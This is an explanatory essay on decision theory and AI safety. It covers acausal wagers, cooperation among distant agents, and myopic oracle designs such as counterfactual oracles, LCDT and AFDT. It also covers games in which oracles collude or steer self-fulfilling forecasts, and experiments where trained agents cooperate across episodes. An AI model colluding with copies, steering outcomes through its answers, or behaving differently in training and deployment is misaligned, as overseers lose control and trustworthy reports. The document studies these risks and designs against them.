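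Here too, the agent's goal has to cover what the others achieve. In the sealed gift game, an agent with an episode-bound goal and a perfectly correlated predecessor gains 9 units by giving under EDT and loses 1 under CDT. By the same weighing, it gives if e is above 0.1, and more days or copies wouldn't lower that threshold.

### Weighing two theories against each other

MacAskill and colleagues use two further Newcomb problems to argue that an agent should weigh the stakes under each theory, rather than simply follow the right theory or the one she thinks most likely to be right. In the first, the opaque box may contain a million doses of a cure and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box may contain another million doses and the gum. It seems sensible to take one box in the first case and both in the second.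 In both cases, EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two, so neither explains why the choice should change. An agent who weighs the stakes can make both choices.

They also imagine a book from the future that proves which decision theory is right and costs $5. With ten lives at stake, it would be reckless not to buy it. Yet under either theory, buying the book and then acting on that theory is $5 worse than acting on it immediately. Buying the book makes sense only if there is a way to account for one's doubt.

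To weigh the theories, the agent needs a second-order theory of how to weigh them, and she may be unsure about that too. She would then need a third theory for her doubts about the second, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and leave open whether an agent ought to hedge between theories at all. They defend only the conditional claim that an altruist who hedges should generally follow EDT.

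Hedging between the two theories also requires a common scale of value. They argue that a life saved should count the same under EDT and CDT, because the theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good outcomes are.

A critic could say that this favours EDT from the outset. Some philosophers reject a similar way of comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If the two views agree on the stakes in a world with one person, the total view has far more at stake in a large population, and these philosophers object that it would nearly always win.

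MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose an agent can collect money for a good charity in a Newcomb problem with $10,000 in the transparent box and perhaps $20,000 in the opaque one. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and will give his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as her charity does good. Their choices are perfectly correlated. She has $10,000 at stake under CDT, while the twin's harm reduces what she has at stake under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800.

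The reply shows that EDT can have less at stake, but it doesn't prove that the stakes are being compared on the right scale. Someone who thought each theory should have equal influence, however many copies there are, could rescale the stakes to make it so, and the wager would fail.

### Tiny credences, opposite twins and infinite worlds

If a billion other agents are each correlated with the altruist at 1%, she should take one box as long as her credence in EDT is above about 1 in 88 million. In an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that any credence above zero is enough.

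This makes the wager look like fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a big enough prize should outweigh everything else. Practically nobody can be certain that EDT is false, so EDT would settle nearly every moral decision where it disagrees with CDT, even for an agent who considers it almost certainly wrong. She could ignore very small credences or limit how much the stakes count, but Wilkinson's objections to similar limits on risk would probably apply here too.

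MacAskill and colleagues say the wager against CDT works as well for FDT as it does for EDT. But if FDT and EDT disagree, as they do about XOR blackmail, a larger number of correlated agents can increase the stakes for both theories. The wager then gives the agent a reason to discount CDT but doesn't determine which of the other two theories she should follow.

Anti-correlated agents could cancel out the gains. If G agents are correlated with this one to degree c and B agents are anti-correlated to the same degree, the stakes under EDT are multiplied by

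1 + c × (G − B)

The wager works only if G is well above B. MacAskill and colleagues argue by induction that it is, since the people we know tend to reason in similar ways, and we would need a special reason to think most others do the opposite. If B is much greater than G, the factor is negative and EDT recommends taking both boxes. They think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence.

By that reasoning, EDT probably has more at stake, but the agent can't tell what EDT recommends without knowing which group is larger. The wager extends evidence from people on Earth to an enormous number of agents that nobody has observed.

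In an infinite universe, the number of doses is infinite whether everyone takes one box or two. MacAskill and colleagues use Expected Catching Up, a principle similar to Expansionism. Under this principle, one act is better than another if its expected value eventually stays higher as we consider larger and larger regions around the agent. As the region grows, the difference in expected value grows without limit under EDT but remains 1 life under CDT, so taking one box is better.

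A drawback of this method is that it makes the value of a world depend on where people are. If the people whom the anti-correlated agents save were closer to the agent, Expected Catching Up might recommend taking two boxes, even though the world would contain the same people with the same welfare. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

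The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps the Pareto principle and some other plausible assumptions must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that the wager probably holds for infinite worlds on any view that doesn't leave many of them unranked.

### Red tokens and blue tokens

Correlated agents may also have different goals. Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, are in sealed rooms. Red wants as many red tokens as possible to exist anywhere, and Blue wants as many blue ones. Red can make 1 red token or 10 blue ones, and Blue can make 1 blue token or 10 red ones. If each makes its own colour, there will be one token of each, but if each makes the other's colour, there will be ten of each.

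Under CDT, Red makes the red token because it can't affect the other room. Under EDT, the threshold is the same as in the sealed gift game, so Red should help if Blue's probability of helping is more than 0.1 higher when Red helps than when it doesn't. In the gift game, the agent gave because a gift was evidence of units in its own envelope. Red already cares about tokens in both rooms, but it has no use for the blue tokens it makes, and makes them only because doing so is evidence that Blue is making red ones.

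Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. In *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, Gloor (2017) explains the argument that two agents who reason alike about similar problems will probably reach the same conclusion. Each should therefore compare only the outcomes in which they act alike, and cooperation is the best of these for both.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this to civilisations that are too far apart to affect one another. If the universe is large enough, some of them probably contain agents who reason much as we do but value different things. If we care about what happens there, we can take their values into account here, and doing so is evidence that they do the same for ours. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

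Neither side has to check what the other did. The agents who receive help don't have to be the ones who provide it, because helping anyone is evidence that others in a similar position help too.

Oesterheld's proposal could affect practical decisions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reports an example from Oesterheld about people who campaign for their own moral values. Their campaigning is evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for different values, so the efforts might cancel out.

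### Which distant agents count

Treutlein builds a formal model of this cooperation. Each of n agents has a type, which covers both its values and its situation. An agent knows its own type, t, and believes that any other agent has type s with probability P(s | t). Let u(s, t) be the value that an agent of type s produces for the goals of type t. If value adds up across agents, the expected value for type t is

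EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(s | t) × u(s, t)

The first term is what the agent produces for its own goals, and the sum covers everyone else. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. A compromise then benefits type t if its expected gain from other types' help exceeds its expected loss from agents of type t helping others, with each type weighted by its probability.

In one example, there are two types of agent, and each agent thinks any other is equally likely to be either type. Each agent can produce either 3 units for its own type's goal and none for the other's, or 2 units for each. With only one other agent, each expects 4.5 units for its own goal if everyone is selfish and 4 if everyone cooperates. Cooperation fails here even if their choices are perfectly correlated, because each agent is sure of its own type and has only an even chance of meeting the other type. With ten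 other agents, each expects 18 units if everyone is selfish and 22 if everyone cooperates.

If an agent is sure that everyone else shares its values, there is nothing to trade, and the earlier result for sealed copies applies. The agent also gives no weight to any type of agent that it thinks doesn't exist or can't help. Doubt about whether agents of some type are similar enough to cooperate reduces the weight it gives to that type, just as doubt about whether they exist does.

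The gains can shrink quickly as this weight falls. Treutlein considers two equally common types that each divide resources between their own goal and the other's. If value grows with the square root of the resources, the help that an agent expects and the help that it is worth giving both fall as the other type becomes less likely. The gains last longer if value grows with the logarithm of the resources and each agent has a great deal to spend. These are the gains from cooperation as a percentage of what each type could expect without it, calculated from his formulas:

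| Probability of the other type | Square-root value | Logarithmic value, with a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

### Dividing the gains

The agents also need to choose the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein shows that when values are additive, the agents generally have to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, or they will miss an outcome that is better for all of them. Oesterheld suggests scaling the agents' utility functions to have equal variance, then adding them.

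Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no compromise. In his example, the first agent can give up 1 unit to provide 3 for the second, but the second agent's best action for itself is already the best one for both. The variances are equal, so maximizing the sum requires the first agent to give up its unit. It gets nothing in return and would do better to refuse.

He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that anyone spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. If someone spends x units on Bob's goal in one place, it is worth √(2x) to him, so the first units in each place add the most value for him. If each pursues only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

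Under the Nash solution, both spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Nobody bargains in the cases Treutlein is interested in, but he suggests that the solution could be a focal point, an option agents choose because they expect others to find it natural too. This is his judgement of what similar agents would find plausible, and he has no proof that they would converge on it.

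To represent correlated choices, he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent does what is best for it, given what its own action indicates about the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be dependency equilibria. More generally, any arrangement that is at least as good for everyone as acting separately can be one. The model therefore shows that beliefs supporting cooperation are coherent, but it gives no reason to hold them. If the agents' choices are independent, acting separately is the only equilibrium.

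### The sceptics' case

A follower of CDT has no reason to cooperate with agents she can't affect. Treutlein mentions that the wager might give her a reason if she has some credence in EDT, though the wager would bring its own problems.

Someone who accepts EDT may still doubt that she has the necessary correlations. Red needs to estimate how likely a single agent is to choose as it does, but a person who wants to cooperate across the universe has to estimate this for agents whose values, biology and history she doesn't know. She might also expect people who share her values to be more open to superrationality than others. That would increase the weight of her own type and reduce the gains from cooperation.

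An agent may not even be able to estimate the correlation before choosing. To work out what similar agents would do, it has to work out what they expect agents like it to do, and they are trying to answer the same question. Treutlein admits that agents therefore have to make some choices while forming their beliefs about each other. He quotes a comment on an earlier draft by Max Daniel, who connects this problem to his own scepticism about practical implications for humans and says that writing on the subject has underemphasised it.

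Treutlein's model also assumes that all agents start with the same prior probabilities over types. He warns that without this assumption, the gains could be smaller or the analysis could fail completely.

Smaller groups may do better on their own. When two agents cooperate, a third can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein shows that in some such cases, every deal that leaves nobody worse off than acting separately gives some group a reason to leave. An agent would then have to guess which group to join and how that group would divide the gains.

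The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on the idea lists work published as recently as 2025, but says the idea is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

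## Designing an agent that disregards other episodes

Some AI designers want an agent that ignores everything outside its own episode, even if it could achieve more by taking other episodes into account. Their usual example is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world because people act on them.

Suppose an oracle wants the highest total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), point out that it has a reason to use today's answer to bring about easy questions later, even if that makes today's answer less accurate. An oracle that wants the smallest total error has a reason to stop people from asking questions. If each question is one episode and the oracle has an episode-bound goal, both reasons disappear, at least if it considers only the effects of its choice. Researchers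 call such an agent myopic. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes a similar advantage for a program that imitates a person. If the program is myopic, it would never imitate her badly now to make her easier to imitate later.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, rely on the same property for an oracle that may choose only from a short list of answers that are each harmless. If its reward covered several questions, it could choose answers that cause harm in combination.

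An episode-bound oracle may still influence the outcome it is predicting. If investors trust the oracle, its forecast that share prices will rise can cause the rise. Rubi and Johannes imagine an event that becomes 80% likely if the oracle announces 80%, and 30% likely if it announces 30%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but an oracle that maximizes its expected score would announce 80%, because an event with more lopsided odds is easier to predict. If the penalty is squared error, its expected value is 0.16 for the 80% forecast and 0.21 for the 30% forecast. The oracle would be choosing how likely the event is, for reasons unrelated to what anybody wants.

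### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the oracle answers, receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and then people read the answer. Occasionally, a chance event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The reward is

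R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the value it really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)².

The oracle's answer can affect its reward only if there is an erasure, so it reports the value of F it expects in that case. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the oracle can't improve its score by influencing F.

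Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would make 6 when nobody saw a prediction, an oracle trained to be right about published predictions could announce 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to announce 6, and the company then makes 7.8. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone saw them, but not when people saw them.

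Training takes many episodes, since the oracle learns only from those in which its answer is erased. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check. Checking a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work, for example, requires people to carry out the treatment even when they can't see the oracle's answer.

They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think people would be tempted to do this, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they would still want to know the answer.

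Holtman (2021) generalises the idea in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. His agents find the best action in a model deliberately designed to differ from the real world, then perform that action in the real world. A counterfactual oracle is one of his examples.

### When an episode-bound goal is not enough

Rubi and Johannes's main objection to relying on an episode-bound goal is that the agent may still treat its choice as evidence about its copies' choices. An oracle with such a goal might give an answer that slightly lowers its own score but helps a later copy, because doing so is evidence that earlier copies helped it. In the sealed gift game, an EDT agent with an episode-bound goal gives for the same reason.

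Suppose an oracle loses 0.01 by helping and gains 0.2 by receiving help. By the same calculation as in the gift game, an oracle that follows EDT helps if the probability that it received help is more than 0.05 higher when it helps than when it doesn't. Rubi and Johannes think this kind of cooperation is especially likely when an oracle expects more questions before its first one is resolved. Later answers could then affect the outcome it has already predicted.

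They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world, whether or not the connection is causal. Such an oracle has no reason to steer anything. Other oracles may have a reason to do so, depending on their goal and decision theory:

| What the goal covers | Counts only effects | Also counts evidence or a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy of all its answers | May steer later questions and the outcomes it predicts | May do the same, and cooperate with copies |
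| The accuracy of this answer | May steer the outcome it predicts, but not later questions | May also steer later questions to cooperate with copies |
| The accuracy of this answer if nobody reads it | Has no reason to steer anything, if it is the only oracle | May still steer later questions to cooperate with copies |

Training may not determine which kind of decision theory an oracle follows. If none of the training questions lets it cooperate, it gives the same answers under either kind. One commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post thought that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes an oracle towards it, nobody can yet test for it reliably, and it wouldn't determine the oracle's decision theory anyway.

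Cooperation can also break down if the oracles know their position, as in the gift game when the agents know the date. Armstrong considers several oracles safe together if their episodes lie outside one another and each knows its position.

### A game between two oracles

Armstrong also describes a game between two counterfactual oracles that know each other's code. Each can answer honestly or collude by giving an answer that would change the world in the other oracle's favour if people read it. An oracle receives no reward when people read its own answer, so it can help the other oracle in that case without losing any reward, in exchange for help when its own answer goes unread.

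Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure. An honest answer scores 0.6 and a collusive one scores 0, unless the other oracle has colluded and people have read its answer. In that case, a collusive answer scores 1 and an honest one scores 0. These are an oracle's expected scores, given that its own answer is hidden:

| | The other answers honestly | The other colludes |
|---|---|---|
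| This oracle answers honestly | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| This oracle colludes | 0 | 0.99 |

Each oracle does best by matching the other, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma. An oracle that follows CDT colludes if it thinks the other is more than about 38% likely to collude, and otherwise answers honestly. Armstrong considers a group of counterfactual oracles that follow CDT safe because they won't make deals of this kind. With these payoffs, their safety depends on whether they expect honesty from one another, because collusion is also stable once they expect it.

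Now suppose the first oracle follows CDT and the second follows functional decision theory, so the second considers everything that depends on its decision procedure. The second oracle knows that the first will predict its answer and match it. It expects 0.99 if its procedure colludes and 0.6 if its procedure answers honestly, so it colludes. The first oracle works this out from the second one's code. It expects 0.99 for colluding and 0.006 for honesty, so it colludes too.

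The first oracle considers only the effects of its own answer, given what it expects the other to do. CDT recommends colluding even though the oracle never treats its choice as evidence or as part of a shared rule. Replacing CDT with FDT wouldn't help, because both oracles could then collude deliberately. Armstrong focuses on this case because a designer may control one oracle but not how other people build theirs.

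Two counterfactual oracles can undermine the design even without a deal. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its forecast but that people will read the other's. For the company that would make 6, if one oracle forecasts 6 and people read it, the other should forecast 7.8. In response to 7.8, the first should forecast 8.88, and so on up to 10.5. Except in the rare cases when both answers are hidden, the oracles can end up at the self-fulfilling forecast that each was designed to avoid.

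One might ask the oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world might build another oracle. Rubi and Johannes think the safest assumption is that no oracles can exist, although they don't know how to train an oracle to assume this. A world where oracles can't exist may also be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful. A commenter suggested the smaller change of assuming that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions.

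### Ignoring one's effect on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes lonely causal decision theory, a restricted form of CDT. The agent starts with a causal model, drawn as arrows between events, in which it has marked every agent's decisions. It cuts the last arrow on each path from its current choice to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then gives each of those decisions fixed probabilities, based on what it would have expected itself to do before choosing. Finally, it selects the act with the best effects in the altered model.

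In one test problem, an agent has to match a person's action in each of ten rounds, and it knows what she will do in the first nine. If it gets all nine wrong, she copies it in the last round. Otherwise, she chooses between two actions at random. Suppose a match is worth 1 in each of the first nine rounds and 30 in the last. An agent that follows CDT and cares about the total deliberately fails nine times and gets 30, because matching her in the first nine rounds would give it only 9 + 15 = 24 on average. Under LCDT, the agent believes that its earlier actions can't affect what she does in the last round, so it matches her in the first nine.

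Another problem is a version of the absent-minded driver. The agent first faces a choice in training, where an overseer is watching, and may later face the same choice in use, but it can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training is worth 1 and ends the run, while cooperating leads to the second stage. Defecting there is worth 4 and cooperating is worth 0. If the agent cooperates with probability p, its plan is worth

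(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) = 1 + 3p − 4p²

The best value of p is 3/8, so the agent should defect with probability 5/8. (The proposal's usual answer of 1/3 is for the original driver's payoffs, which are different.) Under LCDT, the agent believes its choice can't influence the overseer, so it is indifferent in training and prefers to defect in use. Since it can't tell the stages apart, it always defects. The designers want this because they can then see the bad incentive during training and correct it.

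LCDT changes which effects the agent considers, not how far its goal extends. In the sealed gift game, an LCDT agent with a beyond-episode goal still gives, because the 10 units reach tomorrow without anyone making a further decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that such an agent could start a long project, like building a factory, if it expected its later selves to continue it.

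LCDT doesn't solve the game between the two oracles either. It would stop the first oracle from trying to influence the second, but the first oracle colludes because it predicts the second's answer, and LCDT allows such predictions.

An LCDT agent also sees no point in asking a person to open a door. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman adds that if a person in the agent's environment provides its reward, the agent considers every policy equally good. The method also fails if the LCDT agent doesn't recognise that something else is an agent. If its model represents a person only as a collection of physical parts, the LCDT agent may find a way to influence her through those parts.

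Another commenter imagines an LCDT agent that can burn a person's kite while he is flying it. The agent must assume that burning the kite won't change what he does, so it may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that he is still flying it. Holtman replies that the model would still produce an answer, though the man in it would be miming with an invisible kite. Hubinger was willing to accept this, since the agent uses the distorted model only to choose actions, not to learn about the world.

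The same commenter's larger worry is that, for a tiny gain elsewhere, the agent would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through other agents' decisions. It might also delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that this wouldn't change its later decisions. Hubinger answers that the aim is to prevent deception, and that an agent that would behave this way in use would also do so in training. He would use LCDT for an agent that imitates a trustworthy process of human reasoning, which doesn't require it to influence anybody. But such an agent may have to simulate people to imitate them, and it would then misjudge how changes to its own simulation affect the result. Hubinger agrees that this is a real concern.

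Self-locating uncertainty causes another problem. Someone could run 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and use a very simple program to reward them for a particular act. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT leaves the causal link from the act to the reward in place. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it may choose almost entirely for the sake of this reward.

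LCDT removes arrows from a causal model, while the agent described in *ACDT* can add them. This agent uses CDT but may draw arrows for links that aren't causal, such as one from its choice to a prediction already made. It then tries to work out which set of arrows fits the world, and can end up behaving like an agent that follows FDT. So a designer who wants a causal agent also has to control which links the agent treats as causal.

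### Assuming a default act

Armstrong proposed AFDT, or anti-functional decision theory, for the case in which other oracles may follow FDT. The designer first picks a default act, such as giving a blank answer. The agent then makes two calculations:

1. It assumes that its decision procedure produces the default act everywhere, including in its copies and in other agents' predictions of it. It works out what everyone else would do in that case.
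2. It holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and chooses the act with the best effects for itself, as a follower of CDT would.

In the game between the two oracles, the AFDT oracle first assumes that it gives a blank answer. The other oracle would gain nothing by colluding with a blank answer, so it would answer honestly. The AFDT oracle then compares 0.6 for honesty with 0 for collusion, and answers honestly. An oracle that follows FDT and predicts this correctly has no reason to collude. Armstrong concludes that a group of counterfactual oracles is safe even if one doesn't follow AFDT, as long as the others do.

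The method works by making the agent reject every deal of this kind, including harmless ones. In Newcomb's problem, an AFDT agent takes both boxes. If its default is to take one box, it assumes the million is there and takes the extra thousand as well, expecting $1,001,000. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets $1,000. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, it defects whatever its default is.

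When the best choice is to do the same as its copy, an AFDT agent repeats its default, even if both copies would prefer another option. It abandons its default when it should do the opposite, because it expects the copy to keep the default, but the copy abandons it too. These mistakes lead to worse outcomes, so an AFDT agent that could design its successor would choose a different decision theory. Armstrong warns that designers would have to make sure that neither training nor the agent's own reasoning removes AFDT.

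The other oracle could also defeat AFDT by colluding no matter what the first one does. The AFDT oracle would then treat collusion as a fixed fact and collude too. Armstrong thinks the agent has to recognise that colluding with a blank answer isn't in the other oracle's interest, and to consider whether some earlier agent built the other oracle to collude for this purpose.

AFDT fails if the agent doesn't know which copy it is. Even an agent that follows CDT may then ask which policy would be best for all the copies it might be, and so no longer treat its own act as separate from theirs. Armstrong suggests telling the oracle that it is the copy in this box, answering this question now, and that it should act as if this were true even if it isn't.

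A commenter asked what distinguishes this box, since a distant superintelligence could simulate an oracle that receives the same question and the same instruction. Another proposed that the oracle should assign zero probability to being in such a simulation. The first replied that designers would have to build this assumption in from the start, because an instruction in the question could appear in the simulation too.

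### Questions that outlast the episode

Even when the design works, an agent that cares only about reward in the near future has no reason to try hard on a question whose answer comes later. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting* (2026), suggests replacing such a question with a chain of shorter-term ones. To forecast an election on 7 November, developers ask the agent in October who will win, in September what it will answer in October, and in August what it will answer in September. They score the August and September answers against the following month's answer, and the October answer against the election result. If each run expects the next to forecast accurately, it does best by forecasting accurately too.

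The chain makes each run's reward depend on a later run's answer. Correlated runs could all give the same arbitrary number, and every run except the last would get a perfect score. But a run that considers only the effects of its answer and knows it is last would give its honest forecast. The run before it would then have a reason to do the same, and so on back to August. Arun therefore considers the final comparison with the real result essential. He is unsure how serious the risk of an agent colluding with its future runs is, since it seems hard to shape the world by answering one question repeatedly.

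If the forecasts are public, they might change how people vote. Arun lists LCDT as a possible way to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, but says such remedies have their own problems and would need changes to work here. An LCDT forecaster would predict the election as if its forecast didn't affect any voter, so the forecast could be wrong if many voters read it.

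## Finding out what a trained agent does across episodes

Designers train most AI systems instead of writing their goals and decision rules directly, so they have to find out afterwards what training produced. A designer may reward each conversation as a separate episode, but the resulting agent won't necessarily treat conversations as separate.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith calls the unit that a designer picks, such as a game of chess, the "intuitive episode". He contrasts it with the incentivized episode, the span of time after an act over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, this span was at most six months, because nothing after 1 July could affect how training adjusted the model, and it may have been much shorter.

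What someone calls an episode often matches the incentivized episode, especially when the environment resets between episodes and actions in one can't affect another. But the two can differ. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and someone might call each prediction an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, training pushes a typical language model to do some work on later tokens while predicting the current one, so the incentivized episode is longer than a token.

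In another example, from Mark Xu, a thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this selection favours agents that do, even if the developers call each game an episode.

The incentivized episode limits which consequences training responds to, but the trained model's goals can extend beyond that episode. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects their actions will have in a trillion years. Yet some people try to influence the world on that timescale.

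Training can also respond to predicted consequences. Suppose a model does something that will bring in gold coins next week. Developers could wait and count the coins before adjusting the model, or a supervisor could predict the number and adjust the model today. If the prediction is perfect, the adjustments are the same. Carlsmith counts next week as part of the incentivized episode only if the developers wait. A company could therefore train a model to pursue long-term profit with a short incentivized episode, by rewarding decisions that look profitable in the long term.

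A commenter on Carlsmith's post called the concept confused. The commenter argued that consequences after the end of training can't, by definition, affect it, but that this doesn't rule out training that directly pushes a model to care about them. If developers could reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and rewarded any sign that it cared about next year, training would push directly towards a beyond-episode goal while responding only to past events. The commenter suggested the name "incentivizing episode" because the definition identifies the period whose events shape the model's incentives, not the period the model is trained to care about.

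Training can favor beyond-episode goals without anyone intending it, as long as models that do well within the episode are more likely to have such goals. The commenter compares this to keeping a number small, which also keeps its square small, whichever of the two one means to control.

Carlsmith had accepted part of this objection in the post. He says that a long-term goal might earn more reward than a short-term one, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for collecting coins. In that case, he says, it is natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the long-term goal. The objection still counts against his claim elsewhere in the study that training, by definition, doesn't directly push models towards beyond-episode goals. Nobody replied under the post. If the commenter is right, a developer who knows the length of the incentivized episode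 still has to test what the model's goals are.

### An agent that plays against its past self

Krueger and colleagues describe their tests as the first published way to check whether a learning method makes an agent act on incentives that its designers meant it to ignore. In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own choice in the previous round, which it doesn't observe. It receives these rewards:

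| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| It defects now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. This is the sealed gift game with stakes of two to one instead of ten to one, so an agent that follows EDT and has an episode-bound goal would cooperate only if p − q exceeded 0.5.

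The researchers wanted the agent to defect because they had set the learning method to count only the present round's reward. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no incentive to change its future circumstances. The researchers had in mind news recommenders that improve their accuracy by making readers more predictable.

They first used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. These agents passed the test, almost always learning to defect. Carlsmith compares such methods to CDT, because they strengthen the actions that do better within an episode rather than whatever led to a good episode. But he wonders whether an unexpectedly good episode might strengthen cooperation anyway.

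A calculation for the gift game suggests that it wouldn't, on average. Suppose an agent gives half the time, so it averages 5.5 units. After a gift from yesterday, giving leaves it 4.5 units above its average and taking leaves it 5.5 above. Without a gift, giving leaves it 5.5 below and taking 4.5 below. If today's action is independent of yesterday's, the agent is equally likely to have received a gift whichever it chooses, so giving averages 0.5 below and taking 0.5 above. Receiving a gift strengthens both actions equally, and only the one unit the agent gives up by giving makes a difference. The two days' actions are roughly independent if the policy changes slowly.

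### How cooperation got in

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learned only from its present reward, and the method ranked the learners by their reward in the last round of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, many learners learned to cooperate.

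One explanation for the cooperation is that selection operates over a longer period than the learners do. If several rounds pass between selections, a learner that cooperates in the early rounds can have a higher reward by the time selection takes place. But learners also cooperated when selection took place after every round.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 1/2, so the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because it follows a cooperative move, but the original earns −1/2 because it follows its own defection. The method then replaces the original with a copy of its copy, which also defects. If both defect again, both earn −1/2 while the remaining cooperators earn 0. Selection then favours the cooperators, because an agent that cooperates now probably also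 cooperated in the last round.

To separate the two explanations, they tested methods that have only one of these features. In one test, they used REINFORCE instead of selection to adjust the learners, maximising total reward over each interval. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round. In the other, they used Q-learning without any outer layer of selection. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, in this case as the action's average reward so far. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate nine times in ten and explored at random otherwise.

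The researchers gave each of thirty Q-learning agents one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting, and set up the first round as if the agent had just cooperated. Ten of them came to cooperate most of the time, around 80–90% in the runs shown. Some agents were still cooperating in much longer runs of 50,000 rounds. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect.

Averaging over the past can make cooperation look better than it is. An agent cooperates about 95% of the time while it prefers to cooperate and about 5% of the time while it prefers to defect, because half of its random choices are cooperative. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in either period. But most of the agent's cooperative moves come from periods when it usually cooperates, so they usually follow other cooperative moves and earn more on average. The pooled data from programs A and B were misleading in the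 same way.

A rough calculation, which ignores the rounds in which the preference changes, shows when this mistake keeps cooperation going. If the agent has cooperated in a fraction u of all rounds, its record gives

p − q = 1 − 0.0475 / (u × (1 − u))

This is above 0.5 when u is between about 0.11 and 0.89. In that range, cooperating has the higher average, so the agent cooperates more until u reaches about 0.89, where both averages are about −0.05. If u falls below 0.11, defecting has the higher average and u stays there. That would explain why the start mattered, and it roughly fits the agents that cooperated, whose two estimates both stayed near −0.07.

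None of these agents needed a goal that covered later rounds, or even a representation of those rounds. In the main experiment, the agent's whole policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. An observer who saw only the cooperative moves could easily conclude that the agent cared about its future self.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and that learner may be its rival in the next selection.

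Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain learners, and none of the thirty Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping worked less well with only ten learners and selection after every round, and cooperation still reached 20% in some of those cases.

The method cuts the link between a learner and its own past, but this may not be enough for more sophisticated agents. If the learners were all copies that reasoned alike, each would still have evidence about what the previous learner chose. An EDT agent with an episode-bound goal could then cooperate for the same reason as before. An agent whose goal covered every learner's reward could also cooperate.

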